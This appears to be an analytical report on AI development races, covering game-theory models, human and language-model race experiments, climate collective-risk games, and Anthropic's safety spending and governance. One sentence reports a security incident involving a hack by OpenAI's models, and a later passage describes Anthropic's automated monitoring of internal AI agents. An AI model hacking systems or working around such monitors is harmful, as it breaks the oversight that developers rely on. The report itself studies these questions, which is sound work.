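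Adding competitors usually raises the chance of disaster. When teams have no information about capabilities, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, that chance is zero for two teams and 60% for five. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states to develop a military technology that may cause a disaster affecting everyone. Each state trades the technology's safety against its performance in the race. In the model, states that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close have more reason to sacrifice safety. An intelligence report about a rival could therefore make a state more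 or less cautious without changing its opinion of the technology's danger.

They also find that more decisive races, in which a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory, are usually more dangerous. The two-company table shows the same pattern down each column. As w rises, a Fast rival becomes more certain to beat a Careful company, so caution is worthwhile only at a higher estimate of the risk.

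### Companies that copy success

The models so far assume that each company works out its best reply. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), companies instead tend to copy competitors that are doing better. Safe companies pay a cost at every step of development. Unsafe companies avoid that cost and move s times as fast, where s now stands for speed, but they have a probability p_r of losing everything they have gained.

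If the race is short, the final prize matters much more than anything a company earns along the way. Two safe players share the prize, and so do two unsafe players, who finish s times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − p_r. Universal safety is therefore better for the players if:

p_r > 1 − 1/s

The population settles on safety only at a higher risk, because an unsafe player that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Copying favours safety if:

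p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, everyone would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. In the simulations, unsafe players dominate when the risk is 60%, and safe players dominate when it is 90%. The thresholds stay the same if some players start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. In races with more than two participants, unsafe behaviour spreads against the common interest over a wider range of risk.

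The players in this model have no opinion about the danger, so a higher risk changes behaviour only because unsafe players do worse and fewer others copy them. Companies could learn this way from frequent, survivable accidents, but not from a catastrophe that destroys everyone. In the main version, a setback hurts only the player that took the risk, although Han and colleagues report the same thresholds for short races when the participants share the damage.

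In long races, where the decisive breakthrough is far off, a company's earnings at each step matter more than the final prize, and safe behaviour becomes much more common. When the risk is low, companies can even be too cautious, and encouraging them to take risks would make them better off. But if an alarming result also convinces a company that the breakthrough is near, it could see more danger and still behave less safely.

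Unsafe behaviour also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) place the same players on networks. The results barely change when every player has the same number of competitors, but unsafe behaviour becomes much rarer when a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few well-connected participants.

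### Two results that seem to conflict

The results of two recent models appear to conflict on whether more danger restrains a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that a worse catastrophe does not deter competitors from deploying a dangerous system. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, conclude that a higher risk of disaster favours pacing.

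In the first model, two players each decide whether to deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all the mental work that humans can. Deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, it is worth V, and the follower receives a share S. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

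The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The player deploys as soon as leading is better, which happens when V is greater than I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π], a threshold that does not depend on D.

For example, suppose that I is 10, π is one half and the follower gets nothing. A player then deploys once V exceeds 20. If D is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only once V exceeds 120, so when V is between 20 and 120 the players race to deploy at an expected loss. The paper calls this range the "suicide region". If D rises to 200, the players still deploy once V exceeds 20, but the region extends to 220.

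The argument compares leading with following. It measures the expected loss against a payoff of zero, which the players would get if nobody deployed, but neither player can bring that about alone. In the model, if one player waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. This is the same as setting w to 1 in the two-company game, where caution also removed no danger.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, g, slower than full speed. When the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a hazard (a chance of disaster per unit of time). A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

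Racing makes capability grow faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because each firm's progress partly cancels the other's. If only one races, it gains the full (1 − g)α. Comparing these two amounts with the hazard gives three cases, shown here for α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½:

| Hazard from racing | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, with no permanent pacing |
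| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing, with permanent racing ruled out |

The three cases match those in the two-company game, where the company always chose Fast below 22%, copied its rival between 22% and 67%, and always chose Careful above that. In the middle case, both firms would usually prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing. Slowing down lowers the leader's expected payoff by about 1.5%, because it gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

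The models' conclusions differ mainly because one firm's restraint has different effects in each. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the more advanced firm's capability determines the hazard, so a pause by the leader makes the world safer until the follower catches up, and the follower can then pause too. In the AGI model, the first deployment ends the race, so waiting lets the other player take the same gamble, with no later chance to cooperate.

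The models also differ in how much the follower receives. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning money, and both earn more if they advance together. In the AGI model's main case, the follower gets nothing. This assumption matters because, in the model's formula, the value at which a player deploys rises without limit as the follower's share approaches one half. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also describes a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that starts before the race is under way. In the RAND model, cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

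The two papers also cover different kinds of alarm. The cancellation applies to alarm about how severe a catastrophe would be. If a player in the AGI model becomes more worried about how likely a catastrophe is, the risk term still cancels, but the player should wait for a more valuable system because it is less likely to collect its prize. If I is 10 and the follower gets nothing, lowering π from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the value at which a player deploys from 12.5 to 25.

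Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions are closer to how AI developers compete now, because developers release one system after another, watch each other's releases, and can pause and resume. The AGI model would fit better if one system were about to give its owner permanent dominance. Companies that disagree about which situation they are in could respond in opposite ways to the same evidence of danger.

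Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that firms will accept delay. In the model, safety knowledge advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so the model can't show whether alarm would make them spend more on safety research. If they did spend more and safety advanced faster, pacing would become easier to sustain, because a firm would gain less by racing.

The models also differ on the effects of information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, transparency helps when the hazard is in the middle range, because it lets firms detect cheating and respond. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival notices, and a long enough delay in noticing makes pacing impossible. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities could raise the risk. Their teams can learn that a race is close, but they choose only once and can't respond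 to what they see. According to the AGI paper, monitoring would calm the race while both players were far from the goal, but could start a sprint once one of them learned that the other was about to finish.

### Closeness, carelessness and hostility

Rival threat perception combines three beliefs about a competitor, and they don't all change the response to alarm in the same way.

Alarm usually has less effect on a company that believes its rival is close. The effect depends on how much of its chance of winning the company would keep by being Careful. Suppose the rival is so far behind that the company would win 99% of the time by going Fast and 95% by being Careful. With D = 1 and v = 0, the company should be Careful whenever p is above about 2%. For two equal companies with w = 0.9, the threshold is 67%.

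A company that is far behind may still go Fast. If it would win 10% of the time by going Fast and 1% by being Careful, its threshold is about 82%, because being Careful would remove most of its small chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds more restraint among states that are behind. In their model, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

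Believing that its rival is careless can reverse a company's response to alarm. Suppose a company thinks that its own Fast system would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 50% chance. If both are Fast, the average risk is 40%. If the company is Careful and w is 0.9, the rival wins nine times out of ten and the risk is 45%. A company that wanted only to prevent a catastrophe should therefore go Fast, and the worse it thought a catastrophe would be, the stronger its reason would be.

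In general, alarm about severity pushes a company towards Fast if its own Fast system is less than 2w − 1 times as dangerous as its rival's. At w = 0.9, the threshold is 80%. At w = 1, any safety advantage is enough. The AGI model has the same result, called the "saviour premium": a player that deploys first gains D times the difference between the two players' chances of a safe outcome. If deployment costs 10, and the player thinks its own system is 60% likely to be safe and its rival's 50%, then at D = 50 it deploys once V exceeds about 8. At D = 100, it deploys even if the system is worth nothing.

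This reasoning is dangerous because both companies can use it. Suppose each thinks its own system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 50% chance, but the true figure is 50% for both. They both go Fast to protect the world from each other, and the risk is 50%. If both had been Careful, the risk would have been zero. A company's comparison of its own safety with its rival's therefore deserves more doubt than its estimate of the danger in general.

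A government is hostile if it believes its rival's victory would be bad even if the rival's system were safe. Hostility weakens the response to alarm but doesn't reverse it. When the two systems are equally dangerous and w is 0.9, lowering v from 0.5 to −1 raises the threshold for caution from 50% to 80%, but more alarm still favours being Careful. If a government is so hostile that it thinks a safe rival victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, the rival's carelessness becomes irrelevant, and news that the rival has become more careful gives the government no reason to slow down.

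All three beliefs matter less for safety work that costs money but doesn't slow a company down. Suppose both companies in the game are Fast, and one could reduce its own risk from 50% to 40% without falling behind. At D = 1, the reduction is worth 0.1 to that company, half of what it would be worth to a sole developer, because the company wins only half the races. If D rises to 3, the value doubles to 0.2. So even a company that feels it has to race should respond to alarm by spending more on this kind of work.

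The first company may also want to share its safety results with its rival. If the rival uses the same method to reduce its own risk by ten percentage points, the first company gains another 0.05 at D = 1 and v = 0. If the first company thinks the rival's safe victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, it gains nothing from sharing. A hostile company may therefore keep a safety technique to itself even when sharing it would cost nothing.

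## What do race experiments show about risk and caution?

The race models predict that competitors will become careful once the risk is high enough, but the models assume that each competitor either works out its best response to the others or copies whoever is doing best. Experiments put real people in a similar position. The experimenter sets the risk, so a change in caution can't come from lawsuits, nervous customers or growing revenue, as it can in a company.

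### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 340 who finished received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. Each played the part of a company racing against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more straight away: 4.8p rather than 2p against a Safe competitor, and 4p rather than 1.2p against an Unsafe one. After each round, the players saw each other's choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won £2, and tied players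 split it.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The experimenters set a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% and told the players what it was. The chance of a setback was this maximum multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. If the maximum was 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk and kept the pennies from each round.

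The table shows what a player could expect to earn from a race of average length if both players made the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often people actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.19 | £0.11 | 64.0% |
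| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £0.97 | £0.11 | 55.8% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £0.24 | £0.11 | 56.4% |

Choosing Safe means accepting a small delay, since it gives up half a step. People told of a 10% maximum risk chose Safe 36.0% of the time, and people told of 60% chose it 44.2% of the time, an elasticity of about 0.11 on the logarithmic measure. People told of 90% were no more careful than those told of 60%, so the elasticity between those two levels was roughly zero.

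Even the eight-point difference is doubtful. The experimenters had planned to compare only 60% with 90%, and found no effect. They added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two, and collected its data months later from a sample that was 69% South African, compared with 23% for the 60% group. The difference between the 10% and 60% groups is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the test treats the two people in a race as independent, although they were reacting to each other. In a regression that accounts for the pairing and for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk, the difference is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

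The lack of any difference between 60% and 90% is surprising. Suppose each player makes one choice and keeps it for the whole race. By the payoffs in the table, a player facing a 60% maximum risk should choose Safe only if the competitor is at least 68% likely to do the same. At 90%, the required chance falls to about 3%, because winning with Unsafe choices is worth so little. Almost everyone should therefore have switched to Safe, even people who barely trusted their competitor.

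Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy successful strategies. When players copy success closely, the model predicts that they choose Unsafe 99.2% of the time at 10% risk, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. But people chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% risk. The model comes closer to the human results only when its players copy success weakly and often change strategy at random.

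Personal attitudes to risk don't explain the result. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, from a guaranteed payment to a coin flip between almost nothing and a large prize. People who chose the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

### What people responded to instead

The competitor's last move predicted a player's next choice much better than the stated risk did. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the competitor had just chosen Unsafe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

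The effect of being behind is less clear than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. This estimate is only just significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant if the regression omits the player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with those ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may be partly because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who prefer them tend to be ahead.

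The experimenters looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Every participant had a competitor, so the results can't show how much more careful people would have been alone. If the patterns are real, a company's caution may depend more on what it last saw its rival do than on its own estimate of the danger. That would fit the models' prediction that a moderately alarmed company needs some trust in its rival before it will slow down. The prediction fits less well with participants' indifference to a risk so high that, according to the models, they needed almost no trust to slow down.

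### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for the seven models they compared with people ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%.

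The models also responded differently to the stated risk. These are the shares of Unsafe choices for people and five of the models, starting with the least careful at the lowest risk:

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | People | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
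| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano rarely chose it at any level. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Each figure for a model in the table comes from only ten races, but the differences between models are far too large to be chance.

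People's play varied much more than play by copies of one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's games fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A model can therefore match the human average without behaving like people. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human one, but it responded little to its opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did.

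These experiments are not good evidence about how a company's board would behave. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, a model's share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, so whoever writes the prompt can largely decide the result. By contrast, human players' own attitudes to risk, measured with gambles, had almost no relation to how they played.

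It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It answered 97.4% of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 16.7% of the time. When they gave Qwen the arithmetic for its next move, which a board concerned about the risk would presumably have checked, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52.0% to 60.8%.

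The models had nothing to gain or lose. They had no pay, no shareholders and no colleagues who disagreed with them. Directors have all three, and could themselves die in a catastrophe. The experiment shows that caution can vary greatly between models and with how someone describes the task, but it doesn't show which of these models, if any, a board resembles.

### Paying to prevent a shared disaster

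In the race played by people, only the winner could suffer a setback, so a player could avoid one by staying behind. Falling behind would not protect a company from an AI catastrophe that its rival caused. The race therefore gave players a stronger selfish reason to be careful than a real developer might have, yet they still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

Older experiments on climate change are closer to a catastrophe in this respect, because everyone loses together. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the fund bought a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell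 short, they all risked losing the rest of their money, with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90% depending on the group.

Groups contributed more when the risk was high. Even so, only about half of the groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated this version of the game. Groups facing the lower risks generally failed.

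At the lower risks, failure was not necessarily a mistake. An equal share of the target was €20 each:

| Probability of loss if the group fails | Expected money left if nobody pays | Money left if everyone pays €20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | €20 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 90% | €4 | €20 |

When the stated risk was 10%, players who cared only about their own money were better off letting the group fail. At 50% they did equally well either way, and at 90% they were better off meeting the target. The model of a single decision-maker has the same kind of threshold, since that person should spend nothing on safety until the expected loss is large enough. Raising the stated risk from 10% to 40% would have given these players no financial reason to meet the target, however seriously they took the risk.

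The failures at 90% have a different explanation. Nobody could pay the €120 alone, and each player did best if the others paid most of it. Many of the groups that failed came close, which is the worst result because the players paid almost the full amount and probably still lost the rest of their money. In one group from a later experiment with the same rules, five players paid €80 between them and the sixth paid €22. They finished €18 short and had a 90% chance of losing the €138 they had kept.

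These players responded more clearly to a higher risk than the players in the race did, perhaps partly because they were not competing. A player who paid €4 had less money than one who paid nothing, but did not lose a prize to that player. Competition may not explain the whole difference, though, because the experiments also differed in their stakes, rules and participants.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

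The players in the climate game knew that €120 would make them safe. AI developers have no such target, because nobody knows how much safety work would prevent a catastrophe.

In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg compared groups that were unsure how much damage a disaster would do with groups that were unsure of the threshold, the amount they had to contribute to prevent it. Groups still cooperated when they were unsure of the damage, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure of the threshold. Later experiments found the same collapse. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews them, describes catastrophe as "all but guaranteed" when the threshold is uncertain.

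A variation on the €120 game shows why. Suppose the probability of loss is 90%, the other five players have paid €100, and the last player can pay €20 or nothing. If the target is known to be €120, paying leaves the last player with €20 for certain, while paying nothing leaves an expected €4. Now suppose the target is equally likely to be any amount from €60 to €180. The average target is still €120, but paying €20 raises the chance of reaching the target only from 33% to 50%. The last player now keeps an expected €11 by paying and €16 by paying nothing. The other players can make the same calculation, so the fund shrinks.

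Uncertainty about the damage doesn't have this effect. If the player thinks the probability of loss is equally likely to be 80% or 100%, the expected results are the same as if it were 90%, and the last €20 still removes the whole danger.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was below a certain level and fail when it was above it. Their results strongly supported this. Other experiments have found that people still cooperate more when there is an uncertain threshold than when there is none.

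If AI developers behave in the same way, learning that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought may do little to increase their spending on a shared safety problem. Better evidence about how much safety work is enough could do more, even if their estimate of the danger stayed the same. In these games, though, contributions that fall short of the threshold prevent nothing, whereas AI safety work may reduce the risk gradually. A developer that thinks any extra work removes some danger has a reason to spend more even if it will never know how much is enough.

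### From a stated risk to a company's decision

In all of these experiments, players learned the main probabilities from the instructions and had no reason to doubt them. A company has to form its own estimate from incomplete evidence, and its managers may disagree about it. The experiments therefore test whether people act on a risk they accept, but do not measure how hard it is to get them to accept it.

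The players also didn't become more alarmed during the race. Each saw only one maximum risk, and the experimenters compared people who saw different ones. Someone who learns that the danger has risen from 10% to 60% might react more strongly than someone who has only heard 60%, because the change attracts attention. They might also react less strongly, if they have already committed to a fast strategy.

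Few experiments have compared known probabilities with unknown ones. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some found that groups did better when they knew how likely each possible threshold was, while others found no significant difference. These results don't settle whether disagreement over the odds would weaken an AI company's response.

The stakes were also small. The prize in the race was £2, and the climate players could lose at most the €40 that the experimenters had given them. People may take risks with such sums that they would never take with their lives. But no participant was tempted by billions of dollars or the chance to control a powerful technology. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so the size of the laboratory response can't be used to predict how much a company's safety budget would rise.

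The participants in the race and the original climate game also decided only for themselves, whereas a chief executive decides for investors and employees, who can reward or punish the choice. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) tested a version of this in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*. They divided groups of 18 people into six "countries" of three, and one person from each country played the climate game with all three people's money. The probability of loss was 90%.

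In the first game, 33% of the groups of representatives reached the target, compared with 60% of groups of six people who played for themselves. The experimenters had picked the first representatives at random, so the gap doesn't come from voters choosing selfish people. With 15 groups of each kind, the success rates are imprecise, but the representatives also contributed significantly less towards the target. The same person may therefore be less willing to pay for safety when spending other people's money in front of them. The representatives improved with practice, and by the third game ten of their 15 groups were making up for their selfish members, up from four in the first.

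After the first game, the countries could keep or replace their representatives. The representatives they kept had contributed significantly less than those they voted out. Players who had promised to contribute little preferred representatives who made the same promise, while players who had promised a fair share preferred fair representatives. Selfish representatives also earned more for their countries, as long as the others contributed enough to make up the difference. A company's investors could have a similar reason to prefer a chief executive who leaves the cost of safety to competitors, even if they accept that the danger is real.

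## Do the more worried AI companies spend more on safety?

Anthropic's chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down, and the company reports that about 6% of its research compute goes to safety. Determining whether that share reflects greater alarm would require the same figure from a less worried company. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for calculating this figure. Comparisons between companies therefore have to rely on one fairly good number and several weaker measures.

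### Which companies are more worried?

Chief executives' stated probabilities of catastrophe can be used to rank companies by how worried they are only if the numbers refer to the same outcome over the same period. One leader may mean human extinction this century and another any very bad result, so the second could give the higher number while being less worried. The documents companies sign and the requests they make are vaguer but easier to compare.

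Three of the leading developers have voiced similar levels of alarm about AI risk. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included some of the most senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a hack by his company's models was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally".

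The leaders disagreed more about what to do. In September, Amodei asked for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Amodei therefore looks like the most alarmed of the three developers' leaders, but this evidence is indirect, because someone who thinks the danger is grave may still oppose regulation if they distrust the government.

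Anthropic's legal structure gives its leaders unusual freedom to act on their beliefs. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' interests with "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). After it goes public, Amodei and his six co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. This structure would let the founders spend more on safety than other shareholders wanted, but it doesn't commit them to any amount.

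Anthropic's risk reports are closer to a record of what the company believed at a given date. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the February 2026 report's section on AI research and development and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing. The August report described early signs that the models were accelerating research, and growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A company can become less certain about a risk without raising its estimate of it, so it is hard to say how much more alarmed Anthropic became between the two reports.

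Anthropic's share prospectus, which it made public on 26 October 2026, is even harder to interpret. Risk factors take up 94 of its 335 pages, and Muppidi and Hirsch found "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among them. Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list anything that might go wrong, whether or not their leaders worry about it, and a commercial reason not to frighten investors. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

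### Anthropic's 6%

About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July went to safety work. Anthropic published the figure on 17 September 2026 as one of three measurements of the pace of AI development. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations as examples of what counted as safety work.

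Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic also gave a safety share of about 12% for "AI-driven" research and development. Ghaffary combines the two figures into a range of 6% to 12% of computing resources, but they are shares of different totals. For example, if AI-driven work used a quarter of all research compute, safety could take 12% of that quarter and only 4% of the rest, which would be 6% of the whole.

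The company considers both figures conservative. According to Business Today, it says some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. For example, an interpretability researcher might spend a month studying a small model while a colleague's training run uses thousands of chips. Safety could therefore take up much more than 6% of researchers' time.

One week is a short sample because a single large training run can change safety's share of compute. If safety uses 6 of 100 units of compute and a 40-unit run ends without a replacement, safety's share rises to 10% even though safety researchers have no more compute than before. The week also came before Anthropic moved staff to safety work and postponed its next model, so the measurement is more useful as a baseline for later ones than as evidence of how the company responded to the summer's incidents.

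Outsiders could in principle check later figures. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep a database of all its computing jobs and the chip-hours each used. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, the error could exceed all the compute Anthropic reports using for safety. They designed the method to verify a slowdown in capability research, which uses so much compute that an error of this size would matter less.

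### What the share prospectus adds

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the company's three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety is not listed as a main cost, but safety research is presumably part of research and development.

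Tom's Hardware used the filing to estimate how much of the compute bill went to research. It subtracted the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
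| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Spending in the last row rose from about half of all compute spending to about two-thirds. If the July week was typical, and if this row covers roughly the same work that the 6% is a share of, safety work used about 4% of all the company's compute. Multiplying 6% by $5.93 billion would not give Anthropic's safety budget, because the result would leave out salaries and apply a share from one week in July to the six months before it.

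The figure in the last row also grew about fivefold in a year, so spending on safety compute would have more than doubled even if safety's share of that figure had halved.

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the size of the safety share. Compute is scarcer. The company reports that customers want more of it than is available, and it links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If its leaders became more alarmed tomorrow, they could hire people quickly, but most of the extra compute for safety would have to come from other uses.

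Taking that compute from customers would be expensive when demand exceeds supply. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.29 billion, or almost $7 on average for each dollar of compute spent on serving customers, before subtracting marketing costs and payments to partners. An extra dollar of compute might bring in less than the average, but moving it to safety would still mean giving up revenue.

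### Counting staff

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who cites the filing. The 100 people it moved to safety work after the summer's incidents were about 2% of that number. The total doesn't show how many others already worked on safety. Anthropic regards safety as part of every key team's work, so they could be anything from a small group to most of its technical staff.

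Headcounts also miss safety work that software does. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent took it. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases, according to Mint. A company that monitors agents this way could have a small monitoring team and a large compute bill. Comparing headcounts would make it look less committed to safety than a competitor that relies on human reviewers, while comparing compute would do the reverse.

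### Counting publications

Outsiders can count what companies publish without the companies' help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) did this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, using the titles and dates of their publications. Gemini-Flash-3, a Google language model, estimated from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, then ran a separate regression for each company to estimate how safety's share of publications had changed over time.

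| Company | What the study counted | Number | Period | Trend in safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blog posts | 59 | 2016–2025 | Rising |
| Google DeepMind | Papers | 233 | From 2023 | Rising slightly |
| Anthropic | Blog posts | 86 | 2021–2025 | Falling |

Many people in AI safety believe that Anthropic devotes more of its resources to safety than OpenAI or Google DeepMind does. The study's author concluded that someone judging only by current output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally. Google DeepMind, which publishes a lot of work on applications and experimental capabilities, ranked below both. The author discounts that gap because adding a paper to an index differs from putting a post on a company's front page.

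These results are weak evidence about spending, because companies publish safety research more readily than capability research, which could help their competitors. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 projects, ten of them on safety. It publishes eight of the ten and nine of the other 90, so safety makes up 47% of its publications. If it still published eight safety projects but only two of the others, the figure would rise to 80%, even though its research hadn't changed. The rising share of safety research in OpenAI's publications could mean that the company is doing more of it or that it is publishing less of its other research.

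Growing secrecy can't explain the fall at Anthropic, since it would raise safety's share. The study suggests that capabilities teams, such as the one behind the programming tool Claude Code, may have become more vocal. The study also left out a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. If the company gradually moved safety posts there, safety's share of its main blog would fall for that reason alone.

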